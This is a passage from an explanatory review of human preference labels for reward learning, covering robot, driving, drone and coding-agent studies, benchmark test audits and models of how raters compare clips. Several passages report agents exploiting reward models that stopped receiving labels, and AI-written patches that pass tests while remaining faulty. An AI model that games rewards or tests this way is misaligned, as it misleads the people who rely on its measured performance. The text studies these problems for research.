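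The timing of the labels may also have contributed to the gap. The agents trained for 310,000 more steps after the last labels, so raters could not give low ratings to any bad behavior that developed later. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues saw agents exploit reward models that no longer received labels. But the agents trained on synthetic labels got no new labels either, so such exploitation can explain the gap only if the reward models trained on human labels had more errors to exploit.

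Agreement with the true reward had already dropped sharply for standing and running in the second round, long before the robot performed well. This may be partly because the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. Before the first labels, the models had no information about the task, so their disagreements were close to arbitrary. Later, the method probably selected pairs that were hard for people as well.

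Kappa had risen to 0.45 by the last round, so the raters agreed with one another most just before their agents fell behind. The researchers also tested whether agreement could be used to filter pairs. They trained agents on each of three sets of pairs from the first round: the 100 on which the raters agreed most, the 100 on which they agreed least, and 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
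|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The pairs with the lowest agreement were the worst to learn from, so agreement is somewhat informative. But for standing and walking, pairs chosen at random worked better than those with the highest agreement, and for running the difference was within the variation between runs. Pairs on which everyone agrees are probably the obvious ones, and a reward model trained only on those learns little about the rest. The test was also weak, because the researchers discarded 27 of the 200 pairs, so the top and bottom hundred shared 27 pairs, and only about 30 pairs per task had even moderate agreement.

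The return can miss differences in how an agent moves. The agent that learned walking from human labels was in fact running, because both its feet were off the ground at one point. The instructions asked for movement to the right and didn't mention gait, so the raters had no reason to object. The true reward didn't penalize the running much either, since the agents trained to walk still collected 80% of the return.

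### The same labels, different learning methods

Metcalf and colleagues used a single learning method. Yuan and colleagues, whose Uni-RLHF labels did well on Atari recordings, tried several methods on simulated robots, using the same labels for each. About 100 crowd workers from many professions, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics, compared pairs of three- to four-second clips from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded robot behavior. A typical task had 2,000 pairs. Agents then learned from the recordings alone, with a reward model supplying the rewards.

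The researchers combined three learning algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two kinds of reward model. The simple one adds up a reward for each step. The other uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and can weight some moments in a clip more than others. The table shows average scores over nine sets of recordings of running and hopping robots, on a scale where random behavior gets 0 and an expert gets 100.

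| Algorithm | True reward | Simple model: synthetic labels | Simple model: crowd labels | Transformer: synthetic labels | Transformer: crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |

With IQL, the most consistent algorithm, crowd and synthetic labels gave almost the same results. With TD3BC, crowd labels scored 23 points lower than synthetic ones under the simple model and 8 points higher under the transformer. Both models were trained on the same crowd labels, so these differences can't measure how well the crowd understood the task. In one set of hopping recordings, IQL scored 87 with the simple model and 23 with the transformer, again using the same crowd labels.

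Yuan and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. With the running robots, that makes nine combinations of algorithm and task group. Under the simple model, synthetic labels averaged higher in eight of the nine. Under the transformer, crowd labels averaged higher in six, though often by very little. The researchers suspect that the transformer picks out key events more as people do. If so, part of the apparent weakness of human labels comes from a reward model built on the assumption that people give every step equal weight.

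On the robot hand, CQL scored 2 when it learned from the true reward and between 40 and 42 when it learned from labels from either people or a program. A return that depends so heavily on the algorithm is weak evidence about the raters. Each score is also an average of only three runs.

The instructions gave the crowd another reason to depart from the reward. Workers judging the walker had to prefer a robot that walked normally over one that was about to fall, slipped or walked on one leg, even if the second robot had gone further. The 2017 guidance for a similar robot had put distance first. A worker who correctly followed the new rule could therefore contradict a formula that rewards distance.

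### Judging by success in traffic

For simulated driving, Yuan and colleagues measured how often the car reached its goal rather than the true reward. They had built the reward from eight parts and adjusted it several times. It added points for distance, reaching the goal and being in the right lane, and subtracted points for collisions, lane changes and time. Instead of this reward, the crowd got a short list of rules in order of priority, with reaching the end of the route and avoiding a crash first, and speed after that.

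| Driving task | True reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising on a three-lane road | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Left turn at an intersection | 53% | 52% | 70% |
| Responding to cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 70% | 63% | 71% |

On average, cars trained on crowd labels succeeded as often as cars trained on the full formula, and more often than cars trained on synthetic labels. They did better than the formula-trained cars only on the left turn. In one recorded case, the car trained on the formula failed to slow down and hit the vehicle in front, while the car trained on crowd labels stopped, waited and then got through.

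People did well partly because the researchers had given them a better objective than the one in the formula, as with the four-legged Ant in 2017. The highest-priority rule in the crowd's instructions was almost the same as the measure of success, while the formula mixed success with seven other considerations. The workers also applied the rules accurately. In a check on the left-turn task, workers who had seen examples and passed a filter agreed with the researchers' labels 98% of the time.

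Crowd labels may not reflect a single objective when many people contribute to one dataset. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used synthetic labels for its main experiments, then tried the Uni-RLHF crowd labels on the same kind of robot task. It suggests that these labels may combine several distinct preferences, which methods designed for a single rater have trouble capturing. A reward model that fits one formula to two groups with different priorities may match neither.

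### Simpler questions

Agreement is higher when raters have less to consider. In *MENTOR* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), people compared subgoals rather than clips of an agent's movements. A subgoal is an intermediate target that one part of the agent sets for another, such as the next point to reach in a maze. Human labels differed from synthetic ones on 10% to 20% of pairs, both in a four-room maze and in a task where a robot arm pushes a block.

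The true reward for pushing the block was closeness to the goal. In the maze, straight-line distance was misleading because the agent started in the lower right room and had to pass through both rooms on the left to reach a goal in the upper right. The reward formula therefore subtracted 1 point in the starting room, 0.6 in the second room and 0.3 in the third, along with the distance to a fixed point on the way.

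The formula gives −1.35 to a position in the starting room that is 0.30 units from the goal in a straight line. It gives −0.69 to a position in the third room that is 0.59 units away, because that position is further along the route. A rater who went by straight-line distance would wrongly prefer the first position. Zhou and colleagues attribute the disagreements to subjective factors in general, so we don't know how many came from this mistake.

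Agents learned about as fast from the human labels as from the synthetic ones, although the human result comes from one run and the synthetic result from five. The labels affected only the choice of subgoals, and the part of the agent that carried out the movements learned without them. Zhou and colleagues argue that wrong labels therefore don't impair the agent's final performance.

Crowd workers came closest to a known truth when they judged one visible quantity at a time. A hundred workers compared three-second clips of a simulated walker, answering separate questions about attributes such as speed and torso height. The simulator recorded both quantities exactly. If ties count as misses, the workers were right about speed on 86% of pairs and about height on 84%. When they chose one clip over the other, they were right 97% of the time about speed and 98% about height.

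These figures imply that the workers called roughly one pair in eight equal, and that these ties made up most of their "errors". People can evidently see which of two robots is faster. The standing, walking and running tasks were harder because raters had to combine several such observations into one judgment, and they could combine them differently from the formula.

When an attribute has no formula, a simulator cannot compute the right answer, so raters can only be compared with each other. Three of the workers judged 100 further pairs. When they chose a side, all three agreed 99% of the time on speed but 86% of the time on how human the movement looked. Agreement may have been lower on the second question because people differ over what looks human.

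### Comparing the figures

One annotator compared 1,000 pairs of drone maneuvers for *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports correlations between human ratings and benchmark scores separately for different groups of robot tasks.

| Study and task | Raters | What they judged or were told | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues: stand, walk, run | 50 crowd workers per pair, majority label | A short description of each task | Misses | 71%, 75%, 58% in the first round |
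| Zhou and colleagues: maze, block pushing | Human annotators | Which subgoal is more useful | Raters could declare them | 80% to 90% |
| Attributes of a walker: speed, torso height | 100 crowd workers, one per pair | A definition of each attribute | Misses | 86%, 84% |
| The same labels | The same workers | The same definitions | Left out | 97%, 98% |
| Yuan and colleagues: left turn in traffic | Screened crowd workers | Ranked rules and five examples | Allowed at nearly equal speeds | 98%, with the researchers' labels |
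| Bakshi and Bose: opening a drawer | The researchers | A task they knew thoroughly | Left out | 97.6% |
| *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*: drone maneuvers | One annotator | Which maneuver is better | Left out | 60.7% |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*: robot arms, care robots, humanoids | Reviewers | How fully the robot completed the task | None, since reviewers gave ratings | Rank correlations of 0.78, 0.36, 0.26 |

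The figures don't form a ranking of raters. How ties are counted can alone shift a result by more than ten percentage points, as in the rows on the walker's attributes. The effect on the drone result is smaller because the annotator declared few ties. Counting those ties as misses would lower agreement from 60.7% to 56%.

The studies also compared raters against different standards. The simulator's record of speed is exact. The 98% for the left turn measures agreement with the researchers' judgment, which raters can learn from examples. The drone's reward was a formula that captured only part of what an observer values in a maneuver, so low agreement with it can come from the raters' mistakes or from what the formula leaves out.

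The pairs also differed in difficulty. The left-turn clips showed cars that already drove moderately or very well, and the workers' first rule settled any comparison in which only one car arrived or only one crashed. Metcalf and colleagues started with a robot that could not yet do anything. They took the majority of 50 answers, which removes most random errors, yet the attribute labels matched the simulator more often even though they came from single workers. In Metcalf and colleagues' first round, every task used the same clips and treatment of ties, and changing the question from running to walking raised agreement from 58% to 75%.

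## When raters and the reward disagree, which one is wrong?

Low agreement shows that raters and the true reward rank behavior differently, but it doesn't show which is further from the intended objective. When Atari raters penalized deaths that the score ignored, a designer might well have agreed with the raters. Researchers need other evidence to settle these cases, such as a measurement of what a robot did or a ruling from the person who set the task.

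### Two causes of low agreement on robot videos

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a simulated robot with it and revises the function after seeing the result. Two of the researchers rated 257 clips of these robots without knowing which system produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the robot achieved the task) and naturalness (whether it did so in the way the rater expected) on five-point scales. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's own scores, both converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

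| Tasks | Clips | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World: a robot arm presses buttons, opens drawers | 79 | 0.78 (0.60 to 0.89) | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| MuJoCo: simple bodies hop, swim, reach | 41 | 0.57 (0.38 to 0.72) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax: a robot arm feeds, washes or scratches a patient | 70 | 0.36 (0.00 to 0.76) | 0.24 | 0.45 |
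| HumanoidBench: a humanoid walks or crawls | 67 | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.47) | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The correlation between the completion ratings and the benchmark was 0.58 over all 257 clips. The same study found a correlation of 0.83 between the completion and naturalness ratings over 214 clips.

The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but the raters' average score was almost twice the benchmark's on Assistax and less than a third of it on HumanoidBench.

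The Assistax benchmark measures the share of time during which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a set condition. In the videos, the arm reached the patient and held a plausible pose, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the target or how hard it pressed. The raters gave credit for what looked like success, and they were probably wrong, because the robot can't scratch an itch without touching it.

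On HumanoidBench, the reward formula multiplies a score for posture by scores for forward speed and low effort. A robot can do well on all three without moving its legs like a person walking. Nine of the 67 trained robots earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Because learning algorithms often find odd solutions, the researchers also wrote two simple control programs by hand. One made the robot hop while facing backward and the other made it rock in place, and both earned about as much as the trained robots. The formula itself therefore rewards such motion. If the designer wanted the robot to walk, the raters were right to mark these motions down.

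Some of the disagreement on HumanoidBench may still come from the raters, because forward speed is hard to judge when a robot flails. The correlation is also a poor measure of the raters' accuracy here. When nearly all ratings are close to zero, they vary too little to produce a high correlation, even if the raters are right that almost none of the robots walked.

The study used only two raters, both of them authors who knew its purpose and were unusually familiar with the tasks. For completion, they had only 24 clips in common, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 but were identical on only 42% of them. For naturalness, they had 17 clips in common, and the correlation was 0.54. The interval for Assistax is so wide that it overlaps with the one for Meta-World, so the study doesn't establish that people judge assistive robots less accurately. HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks.

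These limits matter less for HumanoidBench than for Assistax. Most people would agree that hopping backward isn't walking, but the Assistax researchers inferred the cause from the videos and did not check whether knowing the contact force would have lowered the ratings.

### A designer who disagrees with the formula

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, the person who designed the reward was also an annotator, and agreed with it on 60.7% of decided pairs. The task was a powerloop, in which a drone flies continuous vertical loops. The reward added points for speed along a circle and subtracted points for leaving the circle's plane and for jerky control commands.

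The annotator compared 1,000 pairs of 1.25-second clips, agreed with the formula on 561, disagreed on 363 and called 76 ties. A misunderstanding of the task can't explain this result. Random slips are also an unlikely explanation, because if the formula were always right and the annotator erred only when guessing at random, they would have had to guess on 79% of the decided pairs.

The researchers conclude that the formula was wrong. They argue that people judge a maneuver as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, and that these qualities are hard to express as a sum of rewards for individual moments.

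But they also acknowledge that the annotator couldn't see everything. A viewer sees the drone's path but not its exact rotation rates or energy use, and the path looks different from another angle. The formula also never declared a tie, even on close pairs. The study reports no repeated pairs, so we can't tell how many of the 363 contradictions the annotator would repeat.

A policy trained on the human labels flew the powerloop in simulation and then, without further training, on a real 220-gram drone. The labels were therefore good enough to teach the maneuver, despite their low agreement with the formula. But policies trained on the formula itself, or on synthetic labels computed from it, also flew the powerloop on the real drone, so the successful flight doesn't show that the annotator was right on the disputed pairs. To test that, the researchers could have asked other people to compare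 the finished maneuvers without telling them how each policy was trained.

The researchers also trained a drone to fly a vertical figure-eight from human preferences alone. They had not written a reward formula for that maneuver, so the raters' labels could not be compared with one.

### When code passes the tests but not the review

Benchmarks for AI coding agents use automated tests as the true reward. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and checks the results. In a real project, a patch (a proposed change to the code) must also satisfy the maintainers, who look after the project and decide what goes into it. Unlike hired raters, maintainers apply their own standard, so their considered judgment is close to the intended objective.

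*Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compares test results with human review on a small sample. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the developers' tests, which the agent never saw. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and found that none could be merged without further work.

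Of those 15 patches, 11 had failed the tests, and the reviewers found that the central function was missing or wrong in all 11. The reviewers therefore disagreed with the test results only on the four patches that had passed. One of those four had a fault in its central function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. The original tests did not check most of these qualities. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch fit to merge.

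The reviewers weren't maintainers of these projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards. For a script that one person will run once, the tests may be closer than the reviewers' judgments to what the designer wants. Even when everyone agrees about what the code does, whether the tests are wrong depends on the intended objective.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison with real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from past problems in open-source software. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so the acceptance rates are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison does show how far two standards can differ on the same work.

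The maintainers could have been wrong too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. The other 32% measure how much review decisions vary between people and over time. Most of the rejections seem to have been over finishing touches, since the maintainers rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable.

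METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. The correction narrowed the gap between the share of AI patches that passed the tests and the share that maintainers accepted from 35 percentage points to 24. Even after the correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The correction assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

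The maintainers rejected some patches for style and others because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. They had to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the passing patches of 2025, so the remaining disagreement comes from other faults.

### Tests that fail good code

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the company's audit of the 27.6% of problems in that benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions.

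METR found less of this. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had picked the most suspicious problems and a flawed test doesn't fail every good patch. METR's sample was also small and not random.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Some tests check for details that the task description never mentions, so correct code fails. Others check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution passes. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit.

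### Reviewers who approve what they can't measure

Software maintainers can make the same kind of mistake as the Assistax raters. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied patches in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Only one patch in nine included a test of the performance it was meant to improve. Most of the tests that maintainers merged also passed on the old, slow code, so passing them was no evidence of an improvement. A maintainer can find a patch sensible without learning whether it makes the program faster, just as a rater can watch a robot arm without learning how hard it presses. Raters of text face a similar problem when they can't check an answer.

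Knowing who wrote the code may also affect a reviewer's judgment. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept new tests from a human author without asking for an explanation if the change had passed the automated checks. For AI-written tests, the figure was 61.5%. The study found no evidence that experienced reviewers differed from beginners in this respect.

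Treating two equally good patches differently because an AI wrote one of them is an error. But reviewers who haven't yet read the code have some reason to be more cautious about AI patches, because many that passed the tests in METR's comparison still had serious faults. METR reduced the influence of authorship by not telling maintainers where each patch came from, although the maintainers may sometimes have guessed from the style.

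### Finding out which side is wrong

Researchers can give raters the missing measurement and ask them to judge the same clips again. For Assistax, they could display the contact force next to the video, but should leave out the benchmark score because raters might just copy it. Ratings that moved toward the benchmark would mean the raters had lacked information, while unchanged ratings would mean they disagreed with the benchmark about what matters.

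METR's study came close to such a test, since the maintainers knew that the AI patches had passed an automated grader. They rejected many of the patches anyway, so not knowing the result can't explain those rejections. *Merged, Not Measured* describes the opposite case, where maintainers lack a measurement, and recommends giving them one they can rerun themselves.

Sometimes a better view of the task is enough to resolve the disagreement. While preparing *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers found that some camera angles hid the outcome. An AI judge had scored those clips anyway, but people noticed the problem when they inspected the videos, and the clips were rendered again. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions, which can make a careful rater look wrong.

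Asking raters how confident they are is less useful. High-confidence ratings differed from the benchmark by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.32 for medium and 0.27 for low confidence, but the gaps between these averages were within the margin of error. On HumanoidBench, raters were highly confident in all 73 naturalness ratings, 70 of which were the lowest possible. The benchmark gave some of the same robots high scores, possibly because its formula is bad.

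Another method is to ask the designer to rule on disputed pairs. OpenAI used a version of this method in its audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five experienced engineers reviewed each one. They formed their own opinions from the task description, the tests and a reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. Disagreements went to further review. The engineers judged 249 of the 286 tasks broken.

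For clips of behavior, the designer should likewise judge each pair without knowing which choice came from the rater and which from the formula. Some pairs should appear twice, because designers are inconsistent too, as suggested by the fact that the maintainers accepted 68% of patches that had already been merged. The designer should also see some pairs on which the rater and the formula agree. The engineers in OpenAI's audit reviewed only flagged tasks, so they couldn't find flaws in the other 445.

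A ruling from the designer can be wrong. The drone's annotator had designed the reward, so the 363 contradictions were already the designer's rulings, but they were made without seeing how jerky the control commands were. Asking the designer again with the jerkiness figures on the screen would separate pairs where the formula left something out from pairs where the designer had overlooked something.

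Researchers can also look for behavior that scores high on one measure and low on the other, such as the backward-hopping robot. One such case proves that a formula can reward the wrong thing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings had low naturalness ratings. A designer can watch 11 clips in a few minutes and decide whether the way the robot moves should count.

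*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic search for grading errors at Cognition, a company that makes coding agents. Each benchmark task's author first plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution. If this works, the grading is too lenient. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the expected one, and if it fails, the grading is too rigid.

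The benchmark also automatically checks that tests written by an agent fail on the original, broken code. This check would catch many of the uninformative tests in *Merged, Not Measured*.

Some differences don't show up in any test of a program's current behavior. In one FrontierCode task, an agent had to send all warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was identical, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, the message would be split between two places. Lu and colleagues count this as a reason to reject the patch. Whether a designer would agree depends on whether they care about future changes or only need today's output.

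All of these searches start from a disagreement, so they can miss errors that the rater and the formula share. One Assistax robot earned a high reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Raters can't measure force from a video, so a high rating would not have shown that the robot was safe. A separate Assistax score, meant to reflect what patients would prefer, was low for the same behavior.

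## What do raters compare when they compare two clips?

A rater who knows the true reward and can see everything that matters may still rank two clips differently from a program that adds up the reward in each. A clip is cut from a longer run, and the program counts only the reward within it, not the situation where it starts or the one where it leaves the agent. A person who watches a car speed toward a brick wall will probably mark the clip down, even if it ends just before the crash.

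Standard training assumes that raters compare the total reward in each clip, because the Bradley-Terry formula does. If people compare something else, training fits the reward model to their choices using the wrong quantity. This also lowers measured label agreement, because researchers usually compute it from total reward and so count some sensible choices as errors.

### Partial return and regret

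The alternatives are easiest to define for a deterministic task, in which every action has exactly one possible result. Let $r_t$ be the true reward at step $t$, and let $V^*(s)$ be the largest total reward that an agent can still collect from situation $s$ if it makes no mistakes. For a clip that starts in situation $s_0$ and reaches $s_T$ after $T$ steps,

$$\text{partial return} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t, \qquad \text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T)\right]$$

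Regret is the highest total reward available at the start of a clip, minus the reward the agent collected during the clip and the most it can still collect afterward. It is zero if every action in the clip was optimal, and positive otherwise.

Suppose two clips start where the best possible total is 10. In clip A, the agent collects 1 and ends where only 4 more is possible. In clip B, it collects nothing but ends where 10 is still possible.

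| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total at the start | 10 | 10 |
| Partial return | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible further total at the end | 4 | 10 |
| Regret | 10 − (1 + 4) = 5 | 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who compares the clips by partial return chooses A 73% of the time, while one who compares them by regret chooses B 99% of the time.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed regret as a model of human choices. In one example, an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Two steps toward the goal and two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The first has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

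The two measures give the same ranking when both clips start in the same situation and run until the task ends. They differ most on clips from the middle of a task whose reward comes late, such as a game of chess or soccer.

### People who had learned the reward

To find out which measure fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. The participants learned the entire reward, expressed in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either ended the trip. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. After practicing on several maps and driving two trips on the final one, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips.

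The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for their answers to a comprehension survey, and 35 more for preferring a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. That left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

The researchers scored each model by the average of $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the choice a participant actually made, so lower scores are better. Guessing would score 0.69, while partial return scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 56% for the actual choices. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

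Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model, which could give any weight to each of the value of the starting situation, the partial return and the value of the final situation. It scored 0.55. The table compares its weights with those of the simpler models. The "expected outcome" model adds the value of the final situation to the partial return and does not use the value of the starting situation.

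| | Value at the start | Partial return | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected outcome model | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret model | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weights fitted to people's choices | −0.53 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

People gave almost as much weight to where a clip ended as to the reward collected in it. They adjusted for the starting situation only about half as much as the regret model requires, which puts them midway between that model and the expected outcome model. Random lapses don't seem to explain the mismatch, because no model's predictions improved when the researchers added the assumption that some answers were random, as Christiano and colleagues had done.

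These participants knew the reward, so ignorance of it can't explain why their choices departed from the sums. They had also learned that the goal was to maximize the van's total earnings, and a rater serves that goal better by considering what happens after a clip ends. A choice that contradicts partial return can therefore be right by the designer's own standard. In studies such as that of Metcalf and colleagues, people may sometimes have disagreed with the program because they were looking ahead, and the agreement figures don't separate those cases from errors.

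In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) later tried to train raters to follow one model or the other. Their control groups, which had also learned the reward but were not steered, provide a further test.

| Control group | Participants | Choices that match partial return | Choices that match regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery van, "Which shows better behavior?" | 42 | 48.6% | 55.9% |
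| Delivery van, "Which path do you prefer?" | 10 | 53.7% | 68.8% |
| Delivery van, same question, another group | 9 | 54.8% | 69.9% |
| Spaceship on a new map with different rewards | 10 | 60.0% | 72.9% |

Regret was ahead in every group, by 7 to 15 percentage points, but it still failed to match more than a quarter of the choices. Raters probably misjudged $V^*$ in some of these cases, since Knox and colleagues designed the delivery game so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out. The people whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did train also found regret more natural. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return.

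All this evidence comes from small grid games studied by an overlapping group of researchers. In the 2022 study, they chose many pairs because the two measures disagreed on them, so the measures would probably be harder to tell apart on random pairs. Raters whose instructions favor partial return, as the Atari contractors' instructions did in 2017, may also follow it more closely than the raters in the van game did.

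### Luck and expected outcomes

When chance affects the result, regret and the expected outcome can rank two clips differently. Suppose one clip shows a person buying a lottery ticket and winning, and another shows a person keeping the money. The winner's clip has the higher partial return and the better expected outcome, because the winner ends up richer. Regret compares the average result of an action with the average result of the best alternative. Lottery tickets lose money on average, so the clip of the person keeping the money is better by this measure.

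A rater who judges by results alone can leave out information that the agent needs. In an example from Knox and colleagues, an agent can play safe and get 0, or gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who follows partial return without error ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so the agent can't learn from these labels whether to gamble, however many it sees. A rater who follows regret would prefer either gambling clip to the safe one when the prize is 11, even if the agent lost, and would prefer the safe clip when the prize is 9.

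It isn't clear which of these things people do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added tunnels to the delivery game that moved the van to another tunnel at random. In a control group of ten people, the expected outcome matched 67.8% of choices and regret matched 65.9%. The experiments give fairly good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, but they don't settle how people treat luck.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, developed a version of the expected outcome model in which raters can be wrong about the future. A rater scores a clip by

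$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V(s_T)$$

where $V$ is the rater's own estimate of the reward still to come. In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly and pays 1 point per step. Clip A costs 1 point and takes the robot to the left edge of a grid, while clip B costs 2 and brings it closer to the treasure on the right. Most people would choose B. A rater who believes that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right would choose A. Both raters want the same thing and differ only in how they think the grid works.

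The regret model can't represent such a mistake, because it assumes that the rater knows the true $V^*$. If a learning program uses this model and correctly represents the grid as not wrapping around, it can explain the choice of A only by inferring that the rater sees some reward at the left edge. If the program instead estimates $V$ separately from the reward, the false belief affects only the estimate of $V$, and the reward stays correct. In chess, a rater may prefer clips in which the opponent loses the queen. The program should learn that the rater expects this to lead to a win, not that capturing queens is the goal.

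Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if raters prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They tested it only on simulated raters. Two of these shared a goal on a 5-by-5 grid but disagreed about whether the grid wrapped around, and the program recovered the same reward from both. The program needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly three times as many as Christiano and colleagues collected for an Atari game. It learned faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the rater's estimates of the future then canceled out.

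Marklund and Van Roy support the claim that real raters anticipate future reward by citing the well-shaped rewards that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017. This evidence is weak because those rewards came from synthetic labels, which don't reflect any anticipation of future reward. The van experiments are better evidence.

### What raters expect of the agent

Raters may also be right about how the world works but wrong about the agent. Regret measures a clip against perfect behavior, both during the clip and after it ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that raters instead imagine how this agent will behave. Its model changes the regret formula by replacing $V^*$, the total reward a perfect agent would collect, with the total reward the rater expects this agent to collect.

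The paper's example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. Suppose that arriving by the cliff road is worth 8, arriving by the inland road is worth 5, and going over the edge is worth −100. A rater who expects perfect driving values the cliff road at 8 and prefers a clip of the car taking it. A rater who expects the car to go over the edge one time in ten values the cliff road at 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2.8 and prefers the inland road. The ranking reverses at an estimated risk of just under 3%. Both raters may have watched the same clip, in which nothing goes wrong, and may care equally about speed and safety.

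According to the paper, when judging clips, raters should ideally imagine the best agent that training on the given pairs could produce, even if another belief would be safer. This agent may be much better than the one in the clips but still far from perfect. The paper tested this idea on a simulated 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth -200. The agent acted randomly a fixed share of the time, and a simulated rater labeled clips using its own assumption about that share.

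Labels from a rater who knew how often the agent acted randomly led to the highest average return at three of the four levels of randomness tested. The exception was an agent that acted randomly 10% of the time, which averaged 1.5 with a rater who knew this and 3.1 with one who expected no random actions. In these tests, underestimating a capable agent lowered returns more than overestimating a clumsy one. When the agent never acted randomly, the average return was 7.9 with a rater who knew this and 3.5 with one who expected half its actions to be random. When half its actions were random, the average was −7.4 with a rater who knew this and −8.5 with one who expected none to be.

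The researchers then tested real people on videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. In each pair, one drive was faster and left less room for error, and the other was slower and more cautious. The researchers told participants in the instructions that their answers would help improve a self-driving car, to make them think about how a car that was still learning might behave.

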